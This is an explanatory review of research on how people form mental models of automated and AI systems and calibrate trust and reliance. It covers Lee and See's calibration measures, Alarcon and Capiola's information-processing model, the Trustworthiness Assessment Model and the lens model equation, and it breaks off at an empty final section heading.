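# How people form mental models of intelligent systems: information-processing accounts and the effects of transparency

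## Trust, reliance and mental models: the basic ideas

People who work with an automatic system have to decide, often many times an hour, whether to rely on it. A pilot may leave the autopilot engaged or take the controls, and a radiologist may accept a program's reading of a scan or overrule it. Few people can inspect the system closely enough to know which choice is right, so they predict its behaviour using a mental model, a working picture of what the system does, how it works and when it fails. Researchers in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, have tried since the 1980s to explain how people form these models and how the models lead them to use or refuse a system.

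One answer treats the decision as information processing. Alarcon and Capiola (2025), in *Explicating the trust process for effective human interaction with artificial intelligence*, argue that transparency gives users more information about a system, which should inform them and lead to calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the system can do. They add that the display must offer the appropriate amount of information, in terms of "both its perceptibility and veridicality".

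Alarcon and Capiola never define perceptibility or veridicality, although a good deal depends on both terms. Their table of constructs has entries for some twenty terms, including curiosity and suspicion, but not for these two. The adjectives appear later, and "veridical" describes both the information a system provides and the user's perceptions of the system. A person can misread a true figure, so the information can be veridical when the perception is not. It seems best to stay close to the ordinary meanings. Perceptibility is the degree to which a user can notice and take in displayed information under the conditions of use. Veridicality is the degree to which displayed information is true of the system it describes. Under this definition, a true figure remains veridical even if a user misreads it, and the error is one of interpretation.

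"Transparency" needs similar care. At one point Alarcon and Capiola describe it as the degree to which users are able to perceive a system's performance, purpose and process. By that definition, a display that nobody notices isn't transparent, so perceptibility is part of what transparency means instead of a condition that might fail. The claim is easier to test if transparency means only giving users information about a system's purpose, process or performance (what it is for, how it works, how well it does). An experimenter can then provide information and find that people missed it, or that it misled them because it was false. It would count against the theory if people noticed true information and still relied on the machine badly.

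### Trust and reliance

Researchers mostly distinguish trust in a machine from reliance on it, though everyday speech treats them as much the same. Trust is an attitude, a person's willingness to be vulnerable to what a system does, while reliance is the behaviour of depending on the system or accepting its output. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, took this distinction from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, who held that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often interfere, so inferring trust from use alone can be misleading. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on. Another may distrust the controller but use it anyway because other tasks are waiting.

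The definition of trust is not settled. Lee and See define it as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, writing in 1995 about trust between people in organisations, define it as a willingness to be vulnerable. Lee and See class that willingness as an intention, which is one step closer to action than an attitude. Alarcon and Capiola treat the attitude and the willingness as one definition. The difference matters little when an experimenter measures trust with a questionnaire and records reliance separately.

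Trust in a machine rests on a judgement that people form from cues. A cue is any observable information from which a person infers something about a system, whether or not a designer chose to display it. Lee and See quote a plant operator from Shoshana Zuboff's 1988 study of computerised workplaces, who used to know how a boiler was running from its sound and the colour of the fire, and who felt uncomfortable once computerisation had taken those signs away. Perceived trustworthiness is a person's judgement, based on such cues, of how well the system meets their standards for a task, while actual trustworthiness is how well the system does meet them.

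When perceived and actual trustworthiness differ, people tend to err in one of two ways. Over-reliance is accepting a system's output when one should not. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, for example, failed to intervene after its automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for a day or more before running aground. Under-reliance is rejecting output when one should accept it, as some paper-mill operators did when they refused to use automated controllers. Lee and See, who recount both cases, use the older terms "misuse" for over-reliance and "disuse" for under-reliance.

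### A worked example

Suppose a program labels photographs. A user sees each photograph with the program's label, and either accepts the label or replaces it. Of the photographs, 80% are clear and 20% blurred. The program is right on 90% of the clear ones and 60% of the blurred ones, while the user, working alone, is right on 75% of both kinds. (The figures are invented.)

| What the user does | Right on clear images | Right on blurred images | Right overall |
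|---|---|---|---|
| Always accepts the label | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Never accepts the label | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Accepts only on clear images | 90% | 75% | 87% |

Each total is a weighted average. For a user who always accepts, it is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84.

Over-reliance in this case means accepting labels on blurred images, which lowers the score by 3 percentage points compared with the best policy in the table. Under-reliance means rejecting labels on clear images, which lowers it by 12. A user in doubt should therefore lean towards accepting, though this follows only from these particular numbers. A user who mistakenly thinks the program is better on blurred images, and accepts labels only on those, scores 72% and would do better to ignore the program.

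A user who knows only that the program is right 84% of the time has good reason to accept all of its answers, because 84% is higher than 75%. Reaching 87% requires a mental model with some structure. The user must know that blur causes the program to fail and be able to see which images are blurred.

The program gets one clear image in ten wrong, and a user who accepts one of those wrong labels has not obviously done anything foolish. But much of the research scores reliance by outcome, so that appropriate trust means using the system when it is accurate and disregarding it when it isn't. Alarcon and Capiola point out that outside the laboratory, the user does not know whether a given output is correct. Whether a person at work should have relied on an output ought to depend on what they could have known at the time.

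### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three measures to describe how well trust fits a machine's capability.

Calibration is how closely a user's trust in a system matches its capability. If the photograph program is right 84 times in 100, a user who expects that accuracy is well calibrated. A user who expects it to be right 99 times overtrusts it, while one who expects 60 distrusts it and will probably do all the labelling unaided.

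Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. For example, a user might expect the program to be right on 85% of clear images and 80% of blurred ones. Weighted by how common each kind is, those expectations average 84%, which matches the program's real accuracy, so a researcher who checked only the average would find perfect calibration. But the user expects accuracy to differ by only 5 points between clear and blurred images, when the real difference is 30. Since 80% is still more than 75%, the user accepts every label and stays at 84% accuracy.

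Specificity is the degree to which trust attaches to a particular part of the system or a particular time. Suppose the program also counts the people in each photograph, but does it badly. A user whose trust has high functional specificity keeps accepting the labels but ignores the counts. Temporal specificity is the degree to which trust follows changes over time. If the camera lens fogs over at noon, trust should fall for the afternoon and recover when somebody wipes the lens. Lee and See include changes of situation under temporal specificity, so the difference between clear and blurred images could belong there or under resolution, though the remedy is the same in both cases.

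Calibration is also hard to measure. Lee and See draw it as a diagonal line on a graph of trust against capability, which assumes that the two share a scale. Percentages work well enough for photographs, but the percentage a user expects is a belief, closer to perceived trustworthiness than to willingness. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* (Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll, 2024) explicitly substitutes belief for willingness, defining calibration by the difference between believed and actual trustworthiness. This is easier to measure, but it leaves out the person whose belief is exactly right and who still won't hand over the task because the consequences of a mistake would be too serious.

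### What "information processing" means

The phrase "information processing" comes from the psychology of the 1950s and 1960s, when processing stages and limits on mental capacity became popular research subjects. Psychologists used the computer as a model for the mind. In 1967, Ulric Neisser defined cognition as all the processes by which sensory input is "transformed, reduced, elaborated, stored, recovered, and used", a definition reproduced in the textbook chapter *Information Processing*. *Information-Processing Conceptualizations of Human Cognition* (Loftus and Schooler, 1985) describes three parts of memory: a sensory memory that holds each input briefly, like a buffer; a flexible short-term or working memory with little capacity; and a long-term memory with practically unlimited capacity.

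Christopher Wickens applied this approach to people operating equipment, and Alarcon and Capiola present their model as an extension of his. The textbook *Human Factors in Simple and Complex Systems* quotes a 2012 summary by Wickens and Carswell, in which an operator perceives information, transforms it, acts on the result and then processes the feedback.

The photograph program illustrates each stage. Suppose the display shows a label and a confidence figure beside the image. In sensing, these reach the eye and enter a short-lived store, which the teaching notes *Human Abilities* compare to a frame buffer, the computer memory that holds a single picture. The next stage is attention, which is limited. Following Wickens, the notes add it to an older model of the mind as a separate resource. A user with a second task to watch may never take in the confidence figure, even though it is on the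 screen. Information the user does attend to enters working memory, where they hold it alongside their own impression of the image. Long-term memory contributes the mental model, which is what the user has already learnt about the program. The user then decides whether to accept or replace the label. The final stage is feedback, but the user learns nothing from that image unless somebody confirms the correct answer.

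The scheme is appealing because it links each failure of transparency to a specific stage of processing. A figure that users overlook in a corner fails at the attention stage, while a list of forty numerical weights overloads working memory. But users don't go through the stages in order. Someone who expects trouble with blurred images looks at them more closely, so the mental model, which the theory places late in the sequence, affects attention from the start.

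### Where the term "mental model" comes from

Kenneth Craik, a psychologist at Cambridge, proposed in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) that the mind carries a small-scale model of outside reality and uses it to try out actions before taking them. Forty years later, two books titled *Mental Models* appeared. In one, Philip Johnson-Laird argued that people reason by imagining the situations that premises describe, not by applying rules of formal logic. The other, which Dedre Gentner and Albert Stevens edited after a 1980 workshop in San Diego, dealt with how people understand physical systems and devices. Donald Norman's chapter in it is the closest precursor to the way researchers now apply the idea to intelligent machines. He found people's models incomplete, unstable and sometimes superstitious, and said designers should help users form accurate ones. Alarcon and Capiola use the term for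 the understanding that a user builds by interpreting information, but then equate that understanding with the user's perceptions of performance, process and purpose. This overlooks the difference between rating a system ("it performs well") and predicting its behavior ("it will fail on the blurred ones"), and only the prediction gets the user from 84% to 87%.

### How the claim reached AI

By 1975, Thomas Sheridan had suggested that trust might govern how people deal with automation much as it governs how they deal with each other. Bonnie Muir developed the parallel in 1987 and wrote about calibrating trust to a machine's capabilities. Muir expected trust to rest first on predictability, then on dependability and finally on faith. In a later experiment by Muir and Neville Moray, however, trust rested on faith early on. John Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant, and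 in 1992 they named performance, process and purpose as the general bases of trust in automation.

Lee and See reviewed this work in 2004 and had already outlined the condition about perceptibility. They warned that "availability of information alone will not ensure appropriate trust", because the presentation must also suit the way people come to trust. They were less committed to a pure information-processing account than their successors' wording might suggest. They described trust as ultimately an affective response, something people feel as well as think about, with reasoning as only one influence on it.

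The machines they had in mind were fairly simple. Lucas and colleagues give robotic arms on assembly lines as the typical case, and quote a later criticism by Erin Chiou and Lee himself that the 2004 approach "neglects relational aspects of increasingly capable automation". Chiou and Lee's article is also one of the two sources that Alarcon and Capiola cite for the claim that relying on a machine is information processing. Alarcon and Capiola apply this claim to machine learning and to explainable AI, meaning methods that produce explanations of another program's outputs. They cite reviews which found that under 1% of studies of explainable AI involved any users. Their article reports no new experiment but offers fourteen propositions for others to test. They call their model ad hoc because they assembled it from earlier studies that used different measures and ideas of trust. The eighth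 proposition is the closest to the central claim, and predicts that users who go solely by the information a system provides will benefit as long as that information is accurate.

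## How a judgement of a machine is built from cues

Users have to infer how reliable a program is from cues, because they can't observe its reliability directly. Two recent models describe the steps of this inference in more detail than Lee and See did. Alarcon and Capiola trace information from the machine to the user's behaviour. In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) present the Trustworthiness Assessment Model (TrAM), which starts further back, with the system's actual trustworthiness, and describes the conditions needed for a user's judgement to match it.

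### Alarcon and Capiola: two sides of a line

In their model, Alarcon and Capiola separate the machine from the user's perceptions of it. The machine includes the algorithm and the cues it gives the user, such as an accuracy figure. They treat these cues as objective because the figure is the same for every user. The user's perceptions of the machine's performance, purpose and process can be wrong. These perceptions lead to attitudes, such as trust, suspicion and complacency, and the attitudes lead to behaviour. As the user sees more of the machine, the perceptions change and the cycle repeats.

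The diagram shows interpretation as grey boxes that straddle the line between its two halves. A box's size represents how much information the user is using, and its position shows where that information comes from. When a newcomer knows nothing about a program and relies on a general belief that computers are reliable, the box is small and mostly on the user's side. When a statistician reads the weights of a regression in a familiar field, the box is large and half on each side. Alarcon and Capiola predict that the statistician will understand the system and calibrate trust better than the newcomer. They don't explain how to measure a box, so it is hard to see what result would contradict this part of the diagram.

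They also map three terms from computer science to the same sequence. Explainability is the machine's output, interpretability is the user's processing of it, and understanding is the resulting mental model. Their example uses LIME, a method that estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a program's label. A list of numerical weights for every pixel would explain why the program labelled a photograph "civilian aeroplane", but hardly anyone could interpret it. Colouring the important patches of the photograph green lets most people see at once whether the program was responding to the aeroplane or to the background.

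The model includes differences between users at three points. When people know little about a machine, they rely on their general beliefs about machines, and this effect should fade as cues accumulate. Personality and expertise also change how people process cues. Some traits may also affect behaviour directly. For example, someone who enjoys hard thinking may check a program's answers whatever they believe about the program.

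The line does not separate the two halves of the diagram cleanly, because the objective half includes human choices, such as colouring the patches green and showing only the most important ones. A colleague's recommendation is also a cue, but it doesn't come from a machine and has no obvious place below the line. Alarcon and Capiola mention a reviewer's point that the model leaves out group dynamics and social norms, and they reply that these were beyond its scope.

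A bigger gap is that the diagram leaves out how good the machine really is. It therefore provides no standard for judging whether a user's favourable or unfavourable perceptions are correct.

### Actual trustworthiness and the user's own standards

In TrAM, Schlicker and colleagues begin with system characteristics, all the facts anyone could in principle know about a system, such as its accuracy on a given set of data, its interface and the company behind it. Whether these facts make the system trustworthy depends on individual standards, which Schlicker and colleagues compare to a list of requirements that a person brings to a task. A system's actual trustworthiness is the list filled in correctly. Its perceived trustworthiness is the list as the user fills it in, with a tick where the system seems to meet a requirement, a cross where it seems to fail and a blank where the user can't tell.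 The user's judgement is accurate when the two lists match.

A developer can measure a program's accuracy on a sample of images but not on every image it will process, so its actual trustworthiness is a latent quantity, like intelligence or extraversion in psychology. People can only estimate it from what they can observe.

Two people can correctly reach different verdicts on the same system. Suppose two doctors are each judging whether a diagnostic program that is right 85% of the time would do better than they would alone. A novice may find 85% good enough, while an expert might insist on 95%. A system can also perform differently for users who share a standard. Schlicker and colleagues imagine two patients who both want a program to classify melanoma with 90% accuracy. If it achieves 95% on light skin and 80% on dark skin, it meets the requirement for the patient with light skin but not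 for the patient with dark skin.

Schlicker and colleagues also describe how perceived trustworthiness becomes trust. They picture perceived trustworthiness as a circle that is all uncertainty at first and gradually fills with evidence for and against the system. Trust begins when the favourable part passes a threshold, which is lower for people disposed to trust. People rely on the system only if the favourable part passes a second threshold, which rises with the risks. Schlicker and colleagues do not specify how cues combine to fill the circle, but they expect that a single cue, or the order in which cues arrive, could shift the balance a good deal.

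The example of the two doctors suggests that a judgement of trustworthiness can be accurate even if trustworthiness depends on each person's list. Anyone who knows the program's accuracy and each doctor's own can work out whether the program would help that doctor. The answer depends on the doctor, but it can still be right or wrong. Schlicker and colleagues argue instead that standards are not arbitrary and that people's lists overlap. That is probably true, but it doesn't settle whether "accurate" has a single meaning, because overlapping lists can still give different answers.

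The objection is stronger when people can't say what their standards are, which Schlicker and colleagues admit may happen. A researcher then can't tell whether a user who makes a surprising judgement has misjudged the system or wanted something unusual from it, so almost any result fits the model. Schlicker and colleagues also accept the odd consequence that people who lower their standards raise the system's actual trustworthiness. For example, a machine becomes more trustworthy when its operator stops caring about errors, even if the machine hasn't changed.

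It seems best to separate the question of how often the program errs on a certain kind of image from the question of whether that error rate is acceptable. The error rate has one correct value, so a user's mental model can be right or wrong about it. Whether the rate is acceptable depends on the user's standards, so a user who knows the correct rate can still disagree with a colleague about whether to accept it.

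### Four ways to get it wrong

In TrAM, the accuracy of a user's judgement depends on four conditions. Relevant cues, those that indicate how trustworthy the system is, must exist and be available to the user. The user must detect them and then interpret and weigh them properly, a step Schlicker and colleagues call utilisation.

A variation on the photograph program shows what happens when one condition fails and the others hold. In this version, the program's errors depend on the camera instead of on blur, and the invented figures stay the same. A fifth of the photographs come from cameras that weren't in the program's training data. The program labels 60% of those correctly and 90% of the rest, while the user alone labels 75% correctly. The user can't tell from a photograph which camera took it. If the screen shows "unfamiliar camera" on the affected photographs and the user rejects the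 program's labels for them, the user and program together label 87% of all the photographs correctly.

If the only cue is irrelevant, the user may do worse than with no cue. Suppose the program words half its labels confidently and half hesitantly, at random, and the user accepts only the confident ones. The score is 84% on the accepted half and 75% on the rest, or 79.5% overall. Human-like features are a common example of an irrelevant cue, according to Schlicker and colleagues. These features can increase trust, but a designer can add them to any system, however bad it is. Liao and Sundar call such cues "prominent irrelevant trustworthiness cues" in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) and ask developers to watch for them.

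If the developers know about the camera problem but leave the warning off the screen, the cue is relevant but unavailable. The user has no reason to treat any image differently, so they accept every label and score 84%.

Detection fails if the warning appears in pale grey and the user overlooks it. The score is 84% again, so an experimenter who recorded only the scores could not tell a missing warning from an unnoticed one. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of information about training data placed behind a link that few people see. Time pressure and limited attention also make users miss cues.

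Misinterpretation produces the worst result in this example. Suppose the user notices the warning but thinks it marks images that the program has examined with special care, and so accepts labels only on those. The score drops to 72%, the same as for the earlier user who accepted labels only on blurred images. Real errors of utilisation are usually milder and involve giving a cue too much or too little weight. Schlicker and colleagues cite studies in which a few personal experiences with a system influenced lay people more than the results of large-scale testing did. Other studies found that an error early in the interaction had more influence than the same error later.

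The first two conditions concern the system and the other two concern the user, so TrAM also distinguishes accurate judgements from justified ones. The user who never got a warning and accepted every label used the available cues properly, so the judgement is justified even though it is wrong about the unfamiliar cameras. Schlicker and colleagues therefore caution against accusing such a person of poorly calibrated trust when the remedy is to show the warning on the screen.

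### The lens model and its equation

TrAM's four conditions come from David Funder's 1995 Realistic Accuracy Model, a psychological account of how people judge one another's personalities. For example, an observer who meets a talkative person in colourful clothes may conclude that the person is an extravert. Funder held that such a judgement is accurate only if the behaviour is associated with the trait and occurs where the observer can see it, and the observer notices it and interprets it correctly.

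The idea that people judge a hidden fact from cues is older and comes from the psychologist Egon Brunswik. Brunswik Society (2025) describes his lens model with the example of forecasting the weather from today's temperature and rainfall. Each cue is a fallible sign of what will happen. One side of the lens shows how the cues relate to the weather, and the other shows how the forecaster uses them. Brunswik's followers later expressed the model as an equation, which the psychologist Ledyard Tucker put into its usual form in 1964.

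To see how it applies to a machine, suppose an operator receives photographs in batches and estimates the program's accuracy on each batch. A researcher knows the true accuracy and has recorded the cues the operator could see, such as average sharpness and the type of camera. The lens model equation is:

rₐ = Rₑ × G × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ is achievement, the correlation between the operator's estimates and the true accuracy across all the batches.
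- Rₑ is the predictability of the environment. The researcher finds the weighted sum of the cues that best predicts the true accuracy, and Rₑ is the correlation between the two.
- Rₛ is the operator's consistency. The researcher finds the weighted sum of the same cues that best reproduces the operator's estimates, and Rₛ is the correlation between that sum and the estimates.
- G is matching, the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high when the operator gives the cues roughly the weights they deserve.
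- C is the correlation between what the two weighted sums leave unexplained. It is above zero if, for instance, the operator has noticed that one photographer's pictures cause trouble and the researcher never recorded who took them.

The equation follows from writing both the true accuracy and the operator's estimate as a weighted sum of the cues plus a remainder. Fitting the weights by least squares ensures that neither remainder correlates with any weighted sum of the cues. The agreement between accuracy and estimate therefore comes only from the correlation between the two sums, G, and the correlation between the two remainders, C. If the researcher scales both quantities to a standard deviation of 1, the sums have standard deviations Rₑ and Rₛ, and the remainders have √(1 − Rₑ²) and √(1 − Rₛ²). Each term of the equation is the product of one pair of standard deviations and the corresponding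 correlation.

Suppose C is zero, the cues are good (Rₑ = 0.8), and the operator is consistent (Rₛ = 0.9) but weights the cues badly (G = 0.5). Achievement is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. If training raises G to 0.9, achievement rises to 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.65. Suppose a redesign then removes the camera type from the display and Rₑ falls to 0.5. Even if the operator uses the remaining cues just as well, achievement falls to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.41, and most of the gain from training is lost.

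Because the terms multiply, the benefits of training and display design depend on each other. The same improvement in weighting adds 0.29 to achievement with the full display but only 0.18 with the reduced one. When C is zero, achievement can't exceed Rₑ, so training could not raise the operator's achievement above 0.5 with the reduced display.

Actual judges tend to score somewhere in the middle of this range. *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation* pooled 29 studies with 1,032 people and found an average achievement of 0.42, ranging from 0.22 for psychology tasks to 0.58 for a mixed group of other professions. These studies covered fields such as medicine, business and education, so they give only a rough idea of how well people judge machines.

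Ann Bisantz and Younho Seong applied the lens model to automated decision aids in the 2000s. An aid assesses a situation from cues, as its operator does, so the lens model can describe the aid as well. Researchers can then study separately how well the aid assesses the situation and how well the operator judges the aid.

The equation has limits as a measure of trust. Correlation ignores a constant error, so an operator who rates every batch exactly 20 points too high still has a perfect achievement score of 1.0. In Lee and See's terms, achievement is closer to resolution than to calibration. Correlation also requires many cases. TrAM defines a relevant cue as one that correlates with actual trustworthiness, so a cue's relevance is defined only across many systems or across many occasions with the same system.

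### Where perceptibility and veridicality fit

Alarcon and Capiola's two conditions on displayed information partly overlap with TrAM's four, as do the terms of the equation.

| Condition in TrAM | Term in the lens model equation | Nearest condition on displayed information |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Rₑ | Veridicality, loosely |
| Availability | Rₑ | None; both presuppose a display |
| Detection | G | Perceptibility |
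| Utilisation | G and Rₛ | None |

Perceptibility fits detection well. It presupposes availability, because information has to be on the display before anybody can notice it. The equation is less useful here because a cue the operator never saw and one the operator saw but ignored both get a weight of zero and lower G by the same amount. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a record of where people looked.

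Veridicality and relevance are easier to confuse, but neither guarantees the other. The statement that the photograph program has ten million parameters may be true and yet say nothing about which labels are wrong. Conversely, a confidence meter that always reads 20 points too high is false every time, but it ranks the labels perfectly, and a user who learnt to subtract 20 would be very well informed. (Outright deception is another matter, since a false display may have no stable relation to the truth at all.)

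The two conditions, perceptibility and veridicality, do not cover utilisation. A notice giving the photograph program's overall accuracy could be large, clear and true, yet a sensible user could still accept every label, as the earlier example showed. Perceptible and veridical information improves reliance only if it is also relevant to the decision and the user interprets it correctly. Alarcon and Capiola give interpretation a large place in their diagram, but their one-sentence summary requires only that the information be perceptible and veridical.

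### Cues that come from other people

Most people judge a system partly by what others say about it. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish primary cues, which come from the system itself, from secondary cues, which result from someone else's assessment. Certificates, manuals and a colleague's testimonial are secondary cues. For example, a developer tests a program and publishes an accuracy figure, which a certifying body uses in its own assessment before issuing a label. A manager buys the program because of the label, and an employee notices that the manager seems pleased with it. Information also flows the other way, as when a user's bug report makes the developer less confident.

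Secondary cues save users a lot of work, and few users could test a system properly themselves. But each cue depends on the standards of the person who made it. Schlicker and colleagues imagine Alice, who thinks a fair system treats everyone equally, and Bob, who thinks a fair system gives more to those who contribute more. If Alice reports that a system is fair and Bob believes her, he may trust a system he would consider unfair, even though her report was honest and correct by her own standard. Schlicker and colleagues therefore want any "trustworthy AI" label to come with a summary of the standards behind it.

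Other secondary cues may mislead because they are fraudulent, like the data in the Volkswagen emissions scandal, or because a colleague passes on an uninformed opinion in good faith. Cues can also be incomplete, as when a developer reports only overall accuracy and so decides for the certifier that other measures of error don't matter.

Liao and Sundar make a similar distinction between cues intrinsic and extrinsic to a model, but they classify some cues differently. They count performance metrics as intrinsic because they come from the model or its development. In TrAM, the same metric is a secondary cue when the user gets it from the developer's report. TrAM's distinction seems more useful for judging honesty, since it draws attention to who chose the number.

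### Tests of the models so far

Few studies test these models directly. TrAM has attracted more empirical work than Alarcon and Capiola's model, but much of that work uses only its vocabulary. *Campus AI vs. Commercial AI* (2025), for instance, uses TrAM to compare how students and employees see a university's chatbot and ChatGPT, and states that it doesn't test the model's mechanisms. In *Trustworthy enough?*, Schlicker, Lechner and colleagues held 51 interviews with 65 people who had used a virtual doctor based on a large language model. Trust ranged from none to complete, and many participants trusted the system only under certain conditions. Participants' standards, their ways of finding and using cues, and the involvement of third parties in developing and testing the system helped explain the differences. These findings support TrAM's choice of components but can't show whether the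 four conditions produce accurate judgements, because interviews of this kind don't compare judgements with a known truth.

Two experiments on secondary cues reached opposite results. Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 people imaginary smart fridges and voice assistants, some with a red, yellow or green label for low, intermediate or high trustworthiness. Trust rose steeply with the level on the label, while advertising slogans made no difference. People who knew more about AI distinguished more sharply between the levels. Unlabelled products were rated about the same as those with a yellow label. According to TrAM, people should have been uncertain about the unlabelled products, but a five-point scale can't separate "I don't know" from "moderately trustworthy".

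Pfeuffer paired labels at random with products that didn't exist, so no judgement could be accurate or inaccurate. Pfeuffer also explained the labels in advance and checked that participants were paying attention. The experiment is good evidence that people use a simple label once they have noticed and understood it.

*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) used TrAM as its framework and found that assurances of quality had almost no effect. Its 520 participants imagined inheriting €100,000 and decided how much to give an adviser to invest. Some had a human adviser. The rest had an automated adviser with no assurance of quality, a certificate from TÜV (a German inspection body), or a formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property for every possible input. Average trust in the automated adviser was 3.16 out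 of 5 with no assurance, 3.06 with the certificate and 3.04 with the proof, even though the proof should be the most relevant cue. The median investment was €65,000 with the proof and €50,000 with the other two programs, but the overall differences in investment could have been due to chance.

The assurances did change how well people thought they understood the adviser. Their confidence in their mental model of it rose from 2.95 with no assurance to 3.30 with the proof. The experiment did not check whether their understanding was correct.

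Participants then learnt how the imaginary investment had gone. Half read that the adviser had gained 10% a year for five years, and half that it had lost 3% a year. Trust differed between the groups by 1.25 standard deviations, a very large effect, although participants were told that the result was partly due to the market. Tausch and colleagues regard this reaction as a mistake, because a proof is better evidence of an adviser's quality than one investment is. Five years of losses are surely some evidence, but it looks like a failure of utilisation that participants reacted so strongly to the returns and were indifferent to a proof.

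It could also be a failure of detection or a result of the wording. The text for the certified adviser included a warning that certification "does not ensure that FinBot functions correctly", and the text for the verified one had a similar caveat about standards and processes. Each participant also saw only one kind of adviser, whereas Pfeuffer's participants saw all three colours and could compare them, which may account for some of the difference between the experiments. Tausch and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control whether people noticed the assurances or how they used them. Eye tracking and a few questions about what the proof guaranteed would have helped to separate these possibilities.

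## What a system can disclose: purpose, process and performance

Lee and See divide what designers can disclose about a system into performance (what it does and how well it has done it so far), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). These roughly correspond to ability, integrity and benevolence, which we might consider when deciding whether to trust a colleague.

Lee and See define purpose as how closely people's use of a system matches what its designers intended, so purpose can change while the system stays the same. The photograph program is serving its purpose when it labels holiday pictures, but not when somebody gives it X-rays. Users can't reliably tell the difference unless the designers have told them what the program is for.

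### Levels of detail

Each kind of information can describe a whole system, one of its functions or sub-functions, or a single mode. Suppose the photograph program, which labels pictures and counts people, also has a quick mode for labelling large batches. In this invented example, its designers could disclose at least nine different things.

| | Whole program | Labelling | Labelling in quick mode |
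|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Sorts family photographs | Names the main subject of each picture | Clears a backlog when speed matters more than accuracy |
| Process | Runs one model for labels and another for counts | Compares each picture with patterns learnt from examples | Works from a shrunken copy of the picture |
| Performance | Gets label and count both right on 50% of pictures | Gets 84% of labels right at normal speed | Gets 70% of labels right |

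A user who has seen only the 84% figure will probably keep accepting labels after switching to quick mode. The figure is true, but it describes a different mode. Accepting the labels is now a mistake, because the program gets only 70% right in quick mode, while the user alone gets 75%.

The table also has no obvious place for the fact that the program does badly on blurred pictures, because blur is a property of the input, not a function or a mode. A designer could fill in every cell and still omit this fact, which is the one that takes the user from 84% to 87%.

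People can sometimes fill such gaps by inferring one kind of information from another. A user who knows that quick mode shrinks the picture may guess that it will miss small objects. Lee and See expect trust to suffer if what users infer doesn't match what they then see. They also cite research on human relationships, which found that trust was more stable when it had several bases instead of one, and less fragile when it was based on someone's motives than when it was based only on their record. This is a reason to disclose purpose and process even to users who mostly care about performance. But stable trust isn't necessarily well calibrated, and it may be slow to fall when the machine gets worse.

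### Agents that make plans

An agent that proposes plans has more to disclose than a program that labels pictures, because an operator may want to know what the agent is about to do. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) proposed a model for this case, usually shortened to SAT. The model builds on Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean together and projects what will happen next. It lists what an agent should show to support each of these.

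Suppose an agent manages drones that are searching for a missing boat. At level 1 it shows its current state, its goals and the action it proposes, such as sending drone 3 to the bridge. At level 2 it shows its reasoning and the constraints on it, such as that drone 3 is nearest and drone 2 is short of fuel. At level 3 it shows its predictions and how uncertain they are, perhaps that the drone will arrive in six minutes and has a 70% chance of finding the boat. Endsley's levels build on one another, but Chen and colleagues don't think an operator always needs all three of theirs. Someone in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

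Level 2 is the same as process information. Level 1 includes purpose, but it means the purpose of the current mission rather than the purpose the agent was designed for. Level 3 adds the most to Lee and See's scheme because it provides a forecast for the case the operator is handling, whereas their performance information covers current and past operation. For the photograph program, the equivalent would be a warning that a particular label is probably wrong.

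In a 2013 paper on human-robot interaction, Joseph Lyons proposed that a robot should convey its intentions, task, reasoning and view of its surroundings. He proposed that it should also convey what it has registered about the human, such as who is doing which part of the job and whether the person is overloaded. None of the other schemes has a clear place for information about the human, which could matter a good deal to an operator who needs to know whether the robot will wait for them.

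### Six types of explanation

Computer scientists have mostly classified explanations by the algorithm that produces them. In *Explaining Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Alarcon and Willis (2023) tried to combine several of these taxonomies into one framework. Alarcon and Capiola, citing that paper, say that many of the distinctions make no difference a user can detect. They prefer a list of six types by Zhou and colleagues (2021), which classifies explanations by what they tell the user. A program that recommends whether to grant parole could offer all six.

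| Type | What it tells the user | Example for a parole program |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | Why the program reached this decision | The prisoner broke the terms of an earlier release |
| Data | What information it used | Prison records from the last ten years |
| Responsibility | Who developed and manages it, and who answers for it | The parole board's director |
| Impact | What its use may do to people and society | Expected changes in reoffending and prison numbers |
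| Fairness | Whether it is biased | Error rates for each ethnic group |
| Safety and performance | How accurate, secure and reliable it is | Results of tests on past cases |

In their diagram, Alarcon and Capiola match rationale and data with process; responsibility and impact with purpose; and safety and performance with performance. They don't list fairness separately because they treat it as part of impact. Responsibility seems a weak match for purpose, since knowing who is responsible for a program doesn't tell anyone what it is for.

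Zhou and colleagues intended the list for explainable AI, but Alarcon and Capiola extend it to every algorithm. A black box, a model too complex for anyone to follow, usually comes with some performance information, but on this view it is short of process information.

Zhou and colleagues don't say whether the types can overlap, but Alarcon and Capiola argue that they do. Their example is the American retailer Target, whose system worked out that a 16-year-old was pregnant and sent her coupons for baby supplies, which angered her father, who hadn't known. The coupons revealed information about the system's performance, since the prediction was correct, and about its impact. The example is slightly odd because nobody was explaining anything to the father, who drew his own conclusions from a cue. The melanoma program's separate accuracy figures for light and dark skin are a clearer case, since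 they are both a fairness explanation and a performance explanation.

The overlap makes experiments hard to interpret. Suppose an experimenter adds error rates for each group to a display, and people then rely on the program more sensibly. The experimenter can't conclude that fairness information caused the improvement, because the users have also learnt when the program fails.

### From output to understanding

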